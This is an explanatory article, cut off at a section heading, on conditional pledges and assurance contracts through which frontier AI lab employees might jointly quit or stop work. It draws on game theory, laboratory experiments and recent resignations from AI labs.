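# Conditional pledges and assurance contracts for AI lab employees

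## What a conditional pledge is and who has proposed one for AI labs

A conditional pledge is a promise that takes effect only once a stated condition is met. In crowdfunding, for example, a backer pledges $50 towards a board game, and the site charges the card only if the campaign reaches its goal. Economists call a conditional pledge an assurance contract when the condition is that enough other people make the same promise, because each signer is assured that others have committed before having to act.

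Since 2023 a few people have suggested conditional pledges for employees of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Employees would promise to quit, refuse certain work or speak out once enough colleagues had signed or their company had crossed a stated line. The literature consists mainly of one fairly detailed proposal from May 2026, a 2023 proposal to pay signers a cash bonus if too few people joined, and some sketches on internet forums. No standing pledge of this kind appears to have gathered signatures at any frontier lab.

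### The problem of acting alone

Researchers who fear what their employer is building can leave. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 over AI safety. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before his equity would have vested, or become his to keep. His resignation post drew more than 115 million views. Fortune (2026) reported that two people still working at Anthropic publicly backed some of what he had written. One of them, Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

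One departure can get a great deal of attention, but it can't take much labour away from a lab, and the lab can hire a replacement. Several researchers had resigned publicly before Coxon over the past few years with warnings of catastrophe, most of them aimed at OpenAI, as Fortune noted. The labs have continued to develop AI.

Small groups run much the same risk as individuals. In 2024, Google fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government, according to the journalist Lovely's May 2026 essay *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. Larger groups have had more success. After widespread opposition among its staff, Google chose not to renew a Pentagon contract called Project Maven in 2019. But Palantir took over the work, so even employees who persuade their own employer to drop a project may only shift it to a competitor.

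Suppose, for illustration, that five labs each have 400 eligible researchers, or 2,000 in all. A researcher who walks out alone gives up a whole salary and any unvested shares, and the industry loses 0.05 per cent of its researchers. If 1,000 walk out together, each may give up just as much, but the industry loses half. A conditional pledge suits someone who would make that sacrifice for the large effect but, quite reasonably, not for the small one.

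Such people exist, though nobody knows how many. In 2025 one Anthropic researcher who works on capabilities (making models more able, as opposed to safer) wrote in a public discussion that they would probably quit if they thought large fractions of the staff at other labs felt as they did. They saw no sign of such a coalition and stayed. Other participants in these debates consider conditional pledges unnecessary, because anyone who thinks the work is wrong can stop doing it. That seems right for a researcher who objects to the work whatever other people do, since a condition would only delay a decision they have already made, but it doesn't address the concern of a researcher who thinks quitting alone would achieve nothing.

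### Letters, pledges and triggers

People often run conditional pledges together with open letters and with ordinary pledges, and the three ask quite different things of a signer.

Lab employees have repeatedly stated their views in open letters. Lovely writes that early in 2026 nearly 1,000 Google employees and over 100 at OpenAI signed a letter against the Pentagon's use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight, and that more than 600 at Google later asked their chief executive to refuse classified work. Google made the deal anyway, and none of the signers had committed to do anything if it did. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter, made no such commitment either. They asked the US government to back international work on tools for pacing automated AI development, Fortune (2026) reported.

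An unconditional pledge binds its signers from the day they sign, however few they are. In 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published a pledge against autonomous weapons, and Google DeepMind and its three founders headed the list of signatories. Signers promised to take no part in developing such weapons, regardless of what anyone else did.

Someone who signs a conditional pledge keeps working as before unless the condition is met. If it never is, the signer's only risk is that the employer finds out. If it is, the signer may face the full consequences all at once. Signatures are therefore easier to collect than resignations, but their number is a poor guide to how many people will act. The pledge's value depends heavily on follow-through, the share of signers who do what they promised once the condition is met.

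The thing they promise to do is the pledged action. What sets it off is the trigger, which can be of two kinds:

- A participation trigger concerns how many people have signed. An example would be: "I will stop work on new models for three months once 1,000 researchers at the five labs have signed this promise."
- A red-line trigger concerns something a company or its model does. An example would be: "I will resign if my employer releases a model that its own safety team has judged too dangerous."

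A participation trigger requires a set number or share of signers, called the threshold, and the people whose signatures count towards it are the eligible pool. Checking the trigger only requires counting signatures, provided that the signers are who they claim to be. A red line generally needs an adjudicator, a person or body that decides whether the company has crossed it. Only a promise with a participation trigger is an assurance contract. A red-line pledge binds an employee who signs it even if no colleague joins. A pledge can also combine both triggers, so that signers resign if the company crosses the line and at least 100 of them have signed by then.

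### The May 2026 proposal

The fullest plan for a participation-triggered pledge is *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted on LessWrong, an online forum whose users have long discussed AI risk. Its author hypothesizes that worried researchers keep working partly because they feel powerless to change things alone. The author also suspects that the public is reassured to see the people who know the technology best continue to work on it.

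A signer would agree to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least K months, on condition that at least N employees at each frontier lab in the world also signed. The author gives no values for N or K. The labs on the provisional list are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

The formula requires N signatures at each lab. In the example of five invented labs, if N is 100, then 500 evenly spread signatures trigger the walkout, although they come from only a quarter of the pool. If all 400 researchers sign at four of the labs but only 99 sign at the fifth, the walkout doesn't happen, despite 1,699 signatures. The rule protects signers from stopping work while a rival's staff continue at full strength, but it also lets staff at the least willing lab block the walkout for everyone. On the author's list, that lab could well be one of the two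 Chinese companies. The author expects researchers there to face more government scrutiny than their Western counterparts, and possibly consequences beyond losing a job, and asks readers whether a version without the Chinese companies would still be worth having.

"Walking away" covers anything other than advancing capabilities. A signer could take a holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or keep coming to work but refuse everything except safety projects. The definition probably has to be this broad for people in very different circumstances to sign the same text. As a result, one signer could keep the pledge by using some leave, while another could be fired for keeping it.

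Before any of this, the author wants a survey asking lab employees whether they would publicly sign any version of the pledge and, if not, what stands in the way. Earlier surveys have mostly asked what researchers believe. The author cites one that AI Impacts, a research group, ran in 2023, in which 73 per cent of respondents expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI-enabled bioweapons and about AI-assisted authoritarian control. That survey went to researchers who had published at leading AI venues, many of whom have never worked at a frontier lab, so it is weak evidence of what people eligible for the pledge believe and no evidence of what they would give up. The author thinks the new survey would probably need approval from a research ethics board, and hence a university or similar partner, because it would collect sensitive answers from people whose jobs could be at risk.

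If the survey found a version with enough support, someone would build a secure website to collect pledges. Signers would give their real names and prove where they worked, though the author knows of no risk-free way to verify a work email address. The organisers would keep the names confidential and publish them only if the condition was met. Meanwhile, the site would show a running count for each lab under a label, such as 27 at "Org. A" and 98 at "Org. B". The public could then see how many researchers were willing to act, and signers could see when the condition was close to being met and make plans.

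Signers could also withdraw. The author treats this option as a minor logistical point, meant for people whose circumstances change, especially those who leave the lab where they signed. It may matter more than that, because nervous signers could watch the public count, and several might withdraw just as the total approached N.

The author claims benefits at every stage, including for a pledge that never takes effect:

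| What happens | Benefit the author expects |
|---|---|
| The survey goes out | Safety organisations learn which barriers keep researchers from acting and can work on removing them |
| Many sign, but too few to trigger it | The public and governments see a willingness to bear personal cost, which is stronger than an open letter |
| The walkout happens | Capabilities work slows for a time, safety research gains ground and governments get longer to act |
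| Few sign, or the pledge never starts | Researchers' reluctance to act counts against leaving the industry to regulate itself |

The case for the walkout is straightforward if the walkout really slows the labs, but the claims about what a failed pledge would show are shakier. A researcher who signs in secret risks little while the threshold N is far away, and one who feels sure that N will never be reached can sign expecting to give up almost nothing. A middling count would therefore be weaker evidence of willingness to sacrifice than the author hopes. A very low count would be hard to interpret, because researchers might be afraid for their visas, distrust the website, or think that their work does more good than harm. An opponent of regulation could also cite the low count as proof that the people closest to the technology aren't very worried.

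The author took the idea partly from the moratorium on mirror life, which means so far hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules that living things use. Immune systems might fail to recognise them. According to the author, synthetic biologists voluntarily halted a line of work they had pioneered because they could not rule out a catastrophe or be sure of controlling the result. The precedent is encouraging in that scientists gave up research that excited them without anyone forcing them to. But it is a better model for the pledged action than for the conditional pledge itself, since the author describes no threshold or hidden list of names in the biologists' agreement. The biologists were also giving up something that nobody had yet built, while a lab researcher would be stopping work on the employer's main product. The author grants that the two communities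 differ in many ways but doesn't discuss the differences.

The author wrote that they could not lead the plan at the time but might later, and offered it to anyone else who wanted to lead it. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that anyone has run the survey or built the site.

### The comments on it

The post asked readers, among other things, whether a conditional pledge was the right approach and which organisation might run one. The most substantial reply questioned whether a walkout would slow AI progress. The commenter argued that if progress depends mostly on computing power and data, researchers matter less than the plan assumes. The commenter therefore wanted the pledge to commit signers to stop their current work and do safety work, preferably on keeping models' reasoning open to inspection.

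The same commenter used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to estimate how long a pause could last before it merely changed which lab was ahead. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro then led with 160. Meta's best model scored 155 and xAI's 154, and the commenter regarded both companies as untrustworthy. The leaders were gaining about 13.6 points a year, so a five-point gap equals a little over four months. The commenter put the lag at two to five months and concluded that a year-long pause could not work without people from xAI. This estimate is rough and relies on a single index, but it ties K to the list of labs, which the proposal itself does not do. A pause shorter than the leaders' head start might need only the leaders' staff, while a longer one needs the followers' staff too.

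The author agreed with much of this but replied that Meta and xAI were already on the list and that, by general consensus, the labs still needed their researchers, though the period in which a walkout would have a major effect might be closing. Lovely similarly argues that once AI systems can do AI research by themselves, companies can replace their most expensive staff with chips, and the staff will lose their leverage. He is more doubtful than the author about what that leverage can achieve even now. He thinks employees have a lot of influence over whether their bosses sign a military contract, but he does not expect them to turn the companies away from what they most want to build, which a halt to capabilities work would require.

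### Other proposals

People on the same forum have also proposed a red-line version, though it has remained a sketch. They argue that many researchers join a lab because of its safety commitments and tell their manager privately what would make them leave. When the company drops a commitment, each researcher has to decide alone whether to leave, and hundreds of slightly different private resolutions put little pressure on anyone. Under the proposal, employees would all sign the same agreement to resign if the company crossed certain lines. A third party would keep the names and tell the employer only how many people had signed. The agreement would not require a minimum number of signers, so ten would be as bound as a thousand, although the employer would presumably take a thousand more seriously. The idea got a mixed reception. One reader came away less convinced that organising lab staff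 was worthwhile, because they could hardly imagine a large fraction giving up unvested stock.

The closest thing to a live case is a union campaign at Google DeepMind in London. Lovely reports that UK staff voted in May 2026 to unionise in support of demands that Google renounce technology meant chiefly to cause harm, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. The organisers said they were considering protests and "research strikes" if Google refused. In a research strike, staff would hold back from work likely to improve products such as Gemini, Google's AI model, but keep making minor updates so that managers did not notice. This resembles a conditional pledge, with Google's refusal as the trigger, but the organisers were only considering a strike and had not promised one. A stoppage hidden from managers would also be unlikely to alert the public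 in the way the May proposal intends.

The May vote left open whether the union could bargain for the staff. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, described an election to be held on 1 December, in which a majority of those voting would make the union the official negotiator for 1,200 employees in London. The union's supporters hoped that more than half of the office would vote.

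## How an assurance contract changes each person's decision

Whether a researcher gains by signing an assurance contract depends on how many others sign. Economists study the choice by fixing the number of other signers and comparing what one person gets from signing with what they get from not signing.

The comparison uses four quantities. The cost of acting, c, is mainly lost pay and unvested shares for someone who promises to quit. The value of joint success to the signer, v, can include the good done to other people if the signer cares about them. The threshold, K, is the number of signers required. The failure bonus, b, is a payment some organisers promise each signer if fewer than K people sign. This section assumes for now that signers keep their word, that signing costs nothing in itself, and that a walkout by K people achieves everything a walkout can.

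| Others who take part | Act without a contract | Sign an assurance contract | Sign one with a failure bonus | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than K − 1 | −c | 0 | b | 0 |
| Exactly K − 1 | v − c | v − c | v − c | 0 |
| K or more | v − c | v − c | v − c | v |

When fewer than K − 1 others take part, one more person can't bring the total up to K, so a researcher who quits anyway loses c and achieves nothing. Signing the contract instead avoids that loss, because the promise never takes effect. This protection is the only difference between an assurance contract and walking out in the hope that others follow.

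When exactly K − 1 others sign, the remaining researcher decides whether the walkout happens. Signing brings v − c and staying out brings nothing, so signing is better if v is greater than c.

When K or more others sign, the walkout happens whatever this researcher does. The researcher gets v − c by signing, or v by staying out and keeping the job. Staying out is better by c, however much the researcher wants the walkout to succeed. Economists call this free riding, and a plain assurance contract does not prevent it.

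Without a bonus, signing is clearly best only for a researcher whose signature is decisive and who values success at more than c. People rarely know in advance whether their signature will be decisive, so they have to weigh the chances. If p is the probability that exactly K − 1 others sign and q is the probability that K or more others sign, signing is the better choice when p(v − c) > qc, or equivalently when v/c > 1 + q/p.

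That condition is hard to meet in a large pool. Suppose any 1,000 signatures from the 2,000 researchers at the five invented labs trigger a walkout. If each of the other 1,999 researchers is as likely to sign as not, the chance that exactly 999 of them sign is about 1.8 per cent, and the chance that 1,000 or more sign is 50 per cent. Signing is then worthwhile only if v is at least 29 times c. A researcher who has no idea how popular the pledge is, and so treats every total from 0 to 1,999 as equally likely, has a 1-in-2,000 chance of being decisive and needs v to be more than 1,000 times c.

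Some researchers would meet even that condition. Anyone who thinks a walkout might help to avert a catastrophe, and who counts the lives of strangers, could put v at millions of times c. Others dislike free riding. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, imagines a town where nobody would knowingly free ride, but nobody knows this about their neighbours. The townspeople still won't contribute, because they don't want to waste effort on a lost cause. For people like that, an assurance contract solves the entire problem. They may be common. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, cite a review of 18 laboratory studies in which 62 per cent of contributors were conditional cooperators, people who give if others give. The Anthropic researcher who would probably have quit if enough people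 at other labs felt the same sounds like one of them. But the students in laboratory studies share only a few dollars, which is much less to give up than a career.

### When people expect the pledge to fail

An assurance contract can also fail because people expect it to. In Tabarrok's main example, a town needs a dike to stop a flood, and the mayor announces that work will begin only if everyone agrees to help. If everyone agrees, each person gets a payoff of 900. If anyone refuses, everyone gets 0. Universal agreement is an equilibrium, meaning no one can do better by changing only their own choice. Universal refusal is also an equilibrium, because one person who switches to agreeing still gets no dike. With 25 townspeople, there are more than 33 million equilibria, and the town builds the dike in only one of them.

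Tabarrok then assumes that agreeing takes a little effort, such as walking to the town hall. This leaves only two equilibria, one where everyone agrees and one where nobody does. Pessimism is now self-fulfilling, because if I expect you to stay at home, I skip the walk, and then you are right to stay at home too.

A lab employee who signs a pledge risks a manager finding out. Good secrecy can make that risk small but not zero, so signing a pledge that fails is slightly worse than never signing. That may be enough to put off a researcher who expects the pledge to fail.

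*Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) reached a more hopeful result about refunds. In its model, residents who want a streetlight each give as much money as they like. A collector buys the light if the total covers the cost and otherwise returns the money. Suppose the light costs 1 and each of two neighbours values it at 0.6. If both give nothing, neither gains by giving alone, because one neighbour would have to pay the full 1 to get something worth 0.6. Refunds therefore don't rule out failure under the ordinary definition of equilibrium.

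Bagnoli and Lipman argue that sensible neighbours wouldn't stay stuck there. Neither would give more than 0.6, so a neighbour who gives 0.4 or less can never get the light. A somewhat larger gift might succeed, and the collector returns it if it doesn't. Bagnoli and Lipman rule out choices that could never be better than some alternative, and assume that neither player fears the other will make one even by mistake. They prove that the remaining equilibria are all efficient, meaning that the residents buy the light whenever it is worth more to them together than it costs.

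Two of the model's features fit a pledge badly. First, everyone in the model knows what the light is worth to everyone else. Bagnoli and Lipman themselves describe this as a very strong assumption, and a researcher at one lab can only guess how staff at a rival feel about stopping work. Second, the residents can adjust their gifts until the total exactly matches the cost, at which point every gift is decisive and nobody can free ride. A researcher either resigns or doesn't, so if the threshold is below the size of the pool, some people can stay out and lose nothing by it.

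Real groups don't reliably reach the efficient outcome, even when contributing money. Bagnoli, Ben-David and McKee (1992), in *Voluntary provision of public goods*, tested a version of the model in which a group could buy several units of the good, and the predicted result did not consistently appear.

### Paying signers if too few people join

To counter pessimism, Tabarrok proposed paying people who sign a contract that fails. He called this a dominant assurance contract, and later work often uses the name refund bonus. An entrepreneur offers a contract to N people. If at least K accept, each person who accepted pays a set price and the entrepreneur provides the public good. If fewer accept, the entrepreneur pays each person who accepted a bonus. In an employee pledge, the cost of acting, c, replaces the price.

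The contract works best when K equals N, meaning everyone must sign. A single refusal then stops the project, so no one can free ride and the bottom row of the payoff table disappears. Someone who signs gets b if anyone else refuses and v − c if nobody does, while someone who stays out gets nothing either way. As long as v exceeds c, signing is best whatever the others do. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy, which gives the contract its name. The bonus can be tiny because, in theory, everyone signs and the organiser never has to pay it.

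Tabarrok's *Making Markets Work Better* (Cato Unbound, 2017) gives a simple case. Ten people each value a project at $100, and it costs $800. Each can promise $80 on condition that all ten do, and anyone who promises gets $5 if the contract fails. A person who expects someone else to refuse can collect $5 by signing, while one who expects all the others to sign can gain $20 by paying $80 for something worth $100.

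When K is smaller than N, people can free ride again. Everyone signing isn't an equilibrium, because any one person could withdraw and still enjoy the project. Nobody signing isn't one either, because anyone could sign and collect the bonus. Tabarrok shows that if v exceeds c, exactly K people sign in every equilibrium where nobody chooses at random, so the project goes ahead and the others free ride. But the theory doesn't determine which K people sign, and if 1,000 of the 2,000 invented researchers have to quit, each would rather be among those who keep their jobs. Tabarrok points out that signing is dominant at any threshold if the organiser can exclude non-signers from the benefit, as the owner of a bridge can, but the organiser of an AI walkout can't exclude anyone from the benefit of a slower race.

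Requiring every signature would remove the temptation to free ride, but a single researcher who thinks the work does more good than harm could then block the pledge. Tabarrok's paper shows that a contract's chance of success depends heavily on how much people's views differ. In one version of the model, each person knows only how much the project is worth to them. If these values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, an entrepreneur who wants the most profit requires about half the group to sign, and the contract succeeds only about half the time. If the values of 100 people cluster closely around the average, the entrepreneur can require all 100 signatures and succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. Lab employees' views on a mass walkout are presumably much closer to the first case.

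The bonus also stops being tiny in that situation. In a large group almost nobody's pledge decides the outcome, so a waverer mostly compares receiving b if the contract fails with losing c if it succeeds. At even odds, b has to be about as large as c, and Tabarrok's equations give the same result for large groups with evenly spread values. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a 2023 LessWrong post, gives a related reason to doubt that these contracts can raise much money. Organisers usually can't identify large numbers of people who all value a good above some minimum.

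### The $500 proposal

A LessWrong user applied Tabarrok's idea to AI labs in a 2023 comment. The commenter thought the labs might be continuing either because most of their leaders and engineers didn't believe everyone would be better off if all the labs shut down, or because most did believe it but hadn't found a way to act together. In the second case, a dominant assurance contract might help. The commenter suggested offering one to engineers at specific major labs. If at least 90 per cent at each lab signed by the end of 2024, the signers would all quit. Otherwise, each signer would get $500.

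The contract needs 360 of 400 people to sign at each of the five invented labs. The organiser would owe the most if everyone signed at four labs and 359 people signed at the fifth. The walkout would then not happen, and the organiser would owe 1,959 signers $500 each, or $979,500 in total. That is a lot for an individual, but a wealthy donor could afford it.

Suppose quitting costs a researcher $300,000 in pay and shares. If she doesn't care about the goal, would keep her promise and has almost no chance of deciding whether the pledge succeeds, a $500 bonus makes signing worthwhile only if the odds of success are worse than 1 in 600, the ratio of the bonus to her loss. The bonus can therefore attract such people while the pledge looks hopeless, but it stops attracting them long before success looks likely. A $300,000 bonus would attract them up to even odds, but the organiser could then owe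 nearly $588 million.

Researchers who do care need less, though still far more than $500. Under the simpler pledge, with 1,000 signatures from the whole pool and each of the others as likely to sign as not, a researcher who values success at ten times the $300,000 cost would need a bonus of about $211,000 to make signing worthwhile. At the very beginning, the $500 might compensate people for the nuisance of signing something they expect to fail, but probably not for much risk that their employer finds out.

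The $500 payment could also attract people who have no intention of quitting and sign in the hope that the contract fails, unless the organiser demands a deposit or some other security. A commenter on *The economics of the asteroid deflection problem*, a LessWrong post on funding public goods, worried that people indifferent to a project would pledge just to get the refund bonus. They might be upset if the project went ahead and they lost their money, or might even try to sabotage it. Sabotage would be fairly easy under the 90 per cent rule, because if 41 of the 400 researchers at any one lab refused to sign, everyone who had signed at any lab would receive $500.

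The 90 per cent rule also drops the requirement that everyone sign, which made signing dominant in the 2017 essay's ten-person contract. Up to 40 researchers at each hypothetical lab, or 200 in total, could stay out and let the other 1,800 quit. This leaves much less room for free riding than a 50 per cent threshold would, and the commenter may have thought it worth accepting to prevent one holdout from blocking everything.

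The commenter also had doubts, and told one possible story about why coordination hadn't happened. In it, Meta's engineers weren't concerned about safety and would never sign. DeepMind's engineers thought it irresponsible to quit and leave the field to Meta, OpenAI's thought the same about Meta and DeepMind, and Anthropic's thought the same about all three. A condition that covers every lab addresses the worry about rivals but, as in the May 2026 proposal, lets the least willing lab block the walkout. If nobody signed at one of the five invented labs and everyone signed at the other four, the organiser would pay out $800,000 and nobody would leave.

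The commenter guessed that company leaders had already tried to coordinate and failed, but suggested a version of the contract for them in case they hadn't. It could be an investment round, so that if too few organisations signed, the safety-conscious ones that had signed would get a financial boost. Money on that scale might matter to a company, but it would also help the signatories build more AI whenever the contract failed, which is somewhat at odds with the contract's purpose.

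A crowdfunding organiser can pay the bonuses on failed campaigns from the surplus on successful ones. Cason and colleagues calculated that if the fundraiser sets the target 10 per cent above a project's cost, this surplus can more than cover the bonuses. In their best-performing scheme, the fundraiser ended up with 16.39 experimental dollars per project, compared with 15.41 without bonuses. The organiser of a walkout has no such surplus, because nobody collects what researchers give up when they quit, so a donor would have to fund the entire bonus.

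### Experiments with refunds and bonuses

Cadsby and Maynes (1999), in *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, tested the effect of refunds alone. They ran 45 sessions with ten Canadian students in each. Every student received 10 tokens a round and privately chose how many to put into a common fund. If the fund reached a threshold of 25, 50 or 75 tokens, everyone received the same reward, including those who had given nothing. In some sessions, players got their tokens back when the fund fell short. Refunds made the most difference at the highest threshold, where the average player had to give up three-quarters of their tokens:

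| Reward to each player | Rounds in which the group reached 75 tokens, without refunds | With refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 2 of 25 | 2 of 25 and 3 of 25 (two groups) |
| 22.5 tokens | 0 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| 32.5 tokens | 4 of 25 | 9 of 25 |

In the row with the smallest reward, the group without refunds contributed an average of 15 tokens a round, while the two groups with refunds averaged 72 and 67 but still nearly always missed the target. Players with refunds had stopped worrying about wasting their tokens, but enough of them still held back a little that the fund fell short. Each figure comes from a single group, so the exact numbers don't mean much, but the pattern fits the payoff table. Cadsby and Maynes also found that groups did worse when players had to give everything or nothing, and a pledge to quit is that kind of choice.

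Refund bonuses have a shorter experimental record, almost all of it from Tabarrok and two collaborators. Cason and Zubrickas ran the first laboratory test, published as *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (2017). They found that people responded to the bonuses broadly as theory predicts, with some systematic deviations. In the 2021 experiment, Cason and colleagues gave groups of ten students two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each student had a private value for the project between 20 and 100, and the group's combined value always exceeded the cost. Students could see every contribution on the screen as it came in.

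Without a bonus, groups funded 43.5 per cent of projects. When the researchers promised contributors an extra 20 per cent of their contributions if the project failed, the success rate rose to 60.5 per cent. When the bonus covered only contributions made in the first minute, the rate was 67.0 per cent, although the difference between the two bonuses could easily be chance. Failed projects also came closer to the target when the bonus covered all contributions, missing it by an average of 29 experimental dollars, compared with 86 without a bonus.

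The size of the bonus seemed to matter. In a smaller set of sessions, contributors who gave at least 30 could earn a fixed bonus if the project failed. The success rate was 50 per cent with a bonus of 3 and 63 per cent with a bonus of 6. Those bonuses were worth up to 10 and 20 per cent of the contribution. A $500 bonus is less than 0.2 per cent of a $300,000 loss, far smaller than the bonuses the experiment tested.

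When students could earn the bonus at any time in the two minutes, many waited until the last few seconds to contribute, and some projects failed because these late contributions fell short. Some campaigns reached a point where one student could profitably complete the total alone, but half of those took more than 110 of the 120 seconds to get there. From then on, each student hoped that someone else would pay. A pledge with a public count and a fixed deadline could easily have the same problem. When only early contributions earned the bonus, the typical time to reach that point fell to 58 seconds, which suggests that an organiser who offers a bonus should pay it only to people who sign early.

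A newer experiment is closer to a pledge because participants could only accept or refuse. *Breaking Ground* (2026), a post on Marginal Revolution, the economics blog where Tabarrok writes, reports the results. Participants played property owners deciding whether to sell to a developer who needed several plots. Owners who held out could earn more than those who sold, just as employees who keep working can do better than colleagues who walk out. By the second half of the sessions, the developer got enough sales nearly twice as often when owners who had agreed to sell received a bonus if the deal failed.

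In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok concludes from the laboratory tests that refund bonuses work. That seems fair for modest sums in a laboratory. In the 2021 experiment, students took home an average of $26.25, and the software carried out every promise automatically, so no student could break a pledge the way an employee could sign and then fail to quit.

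### How people respond to news about others

A field study from Hong Kong involved no contract, but its stakes were closer to those of a real walkout. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, recruited more than 1,200 university students before the annual 1 July march against the rule of the Chinese Communist Party. A week before the march, they asked the students whether they planned to go and how many of their classmates they thought would. The day before, they told a random subset the true share who planned to attend. Afterwards they asked everyone whether they had gone.

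Students who had underestimated how many classmates planned to attend came to expect a bigger turnout and became less likely to go, while those who had overestimated came to expect a smaller one and became more likely to go. This is how free riders would behave, but Cantoni and colleagues found suggestive evidence for other explanations too. Students thought a larger march was more likely to succeed but also more likely to provoke a government crackdown. Some may also have wanted to show how committed they were, which is easier to do in a small crowd.

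The result suggests that displaying a running count of signatures, as the May 2026 proposal would, could persuade some researchers that their signatures aren't needed when the pledge is doing well. But a march has no agreed threshold, and marchers bear the risk and effort of turning out even if hardly anyone joins them. When a pledge has a threshold, news that raises the expected total from far below K to near it makes each further signature more likely to be decisive. Only news that the total will comfortably pass K makes it less likely. Cantoni and colleagues also caution that their finding may be specific to long-running movements in places with some political freedom, and that a large expected turnout may draw people into a one-off confrontation.

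In the crowdfunding experiment, by contrast, students in the groups without a bonus were less likely to contribute in the second minute if the others had given little in the first, and projects that started slowly usually failed. An organiser can't tell in advance which reaction would be more common among lab researchers, and the answer may well change as the count rises. A low early count could discourage people who contribute only if others do, while a count just below K could leave everyone waiting for somebody else to sign.

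## Choosing the action: quitting, refusing work or speaking out

The cost of acting, c, and the value of joint success, v, both depend on what signers promise to do. If each of the 2,000 hypothetical researchers has a 50% chance of signing the 1,000-signature pledge, signing is worthwhile only if v is at least 29 times c. If signers promise to resign, at a cost of $300,000 each, a signer must value success at $8.7 million or more. If they promise a stoppage that costs each of them $30,000, the figure drops to $870,000. But the stoppage will attract more signers than resignation only if they expect it to achieve more than a tenth as much.

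Employees could promise to resign, to stop work for a time, to refuse a named project while keeping their jobs, or to publish a joint statement. Cost is only one of the differences:

| Pledged action | Cost to the signer | Can the signer undo it? | What the employer loses | How outsiders can see it | Influence left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resigning | Pay, unvested shares, sometimes a visa | Only if the employer rehires them | Their labour and know-how, until it finds replacements | Easily, once they announce it | None inside the company, sometimes a lot outside |
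| Temporary stoppage | Pay for the period, and some risk of dismissal | Yes, by going back to work | Weeks or months of labour | With difficulty, unless they announce it, because it can look like ordinary leave | Most of it, if they keep their jobs, and they can stop again |
| Refusing a named project | Perhaps nothing, perhaps a bad review, a transfer or dismissal | Yes, until someone else does the work | Progress on that project, if few others can do it | Hardly at all without a leak | Nearly all of it |
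| Joint public statement | Strained relations with managers, and legal risk if a contract bans criticism | No, because the names stay public | Some reputation, but no labour | At once | All of it, unless the employer retaliates |

### Resigning with a public warning

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic has drawn more notice than any other from a frontier lab. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. On 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he announced in seven posts on X that he was leaving. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). He thought OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because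 they trusted no rival to be as careful.

By 13 September the posts had 169 million views. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), put that at 28 times the audience for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI.

Two colleagues backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, the alignment science lead, wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more concerned. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" and, as paddo noted, published a plan to keep building. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Sanders had called for AI regulation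 before, so Coxon may have prompted the announcement without being the main reason for it.

Almost all of this came from Coxon's warning, and very little from the loss of his labour. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to race would lead to. People seem to have listened, even though he had no scandal to reveal, because he knew the work and had given something up. He left without any Anthropic shares, so he could say he had nothing to gain from talking up the company's value, though he still held shares in OpenAI. Axios noted that researchers who left Google over safety had done so after years there, presumably with their stock already vested.

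If 1,000 people resigned together, their resignations would remove 1,000 times as much labour as Coxon's did, though they would not reach 1,000 times his audience. The signers also could not choose when to leave, as he could. Someone who quits alone can wait for a bonus, a vesting date or the end of a visa application. Under a pledge, the date depends on when the trigger is met, and some signers would be a week away from receiving a large block of shares. An organiser could give everyone three months to leave, which would spare some of them a heavy loss. But it would also give the labs time to recruit, and give each signer time to see who else was really going.

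Two people left Google DeepMind in 2026 over a contract that lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for any lawful government purpose. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned because the deal lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance, Kanchwala reported in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes months of trying to stop the deal from inside. He took his case to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, over lunch, and wrote a framework of limits on government contracts that he says was never evaluated.

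Sofia Liguori, a Google DeepMind research engineer in London, resigned on 20 October. She objected to the Pentagon contract and to Google's work for the Israeli government, and wrote to colleagues that she no longer believed their technology would benefit society on balance. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasted her with the wave of researchers who had quit over fears that AI might turn against humanity.

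There is no sign that either departure changed the contract, but Liguori did win a concession on Google DeepMind's employment terms. These barred staff for life from criticising the company, and she publicised the clause while still bound by it. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reported that in early November a Google executive told UK staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise Google after leaving. Employees still at DeepMind told Steinhorn that the bad publicity may also have made managers more cautious about the union drive. Liguori, who had been part of the drive, helped it from outside by resigning, but presumably gave up her vote in its election.

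### Stopping work for a time

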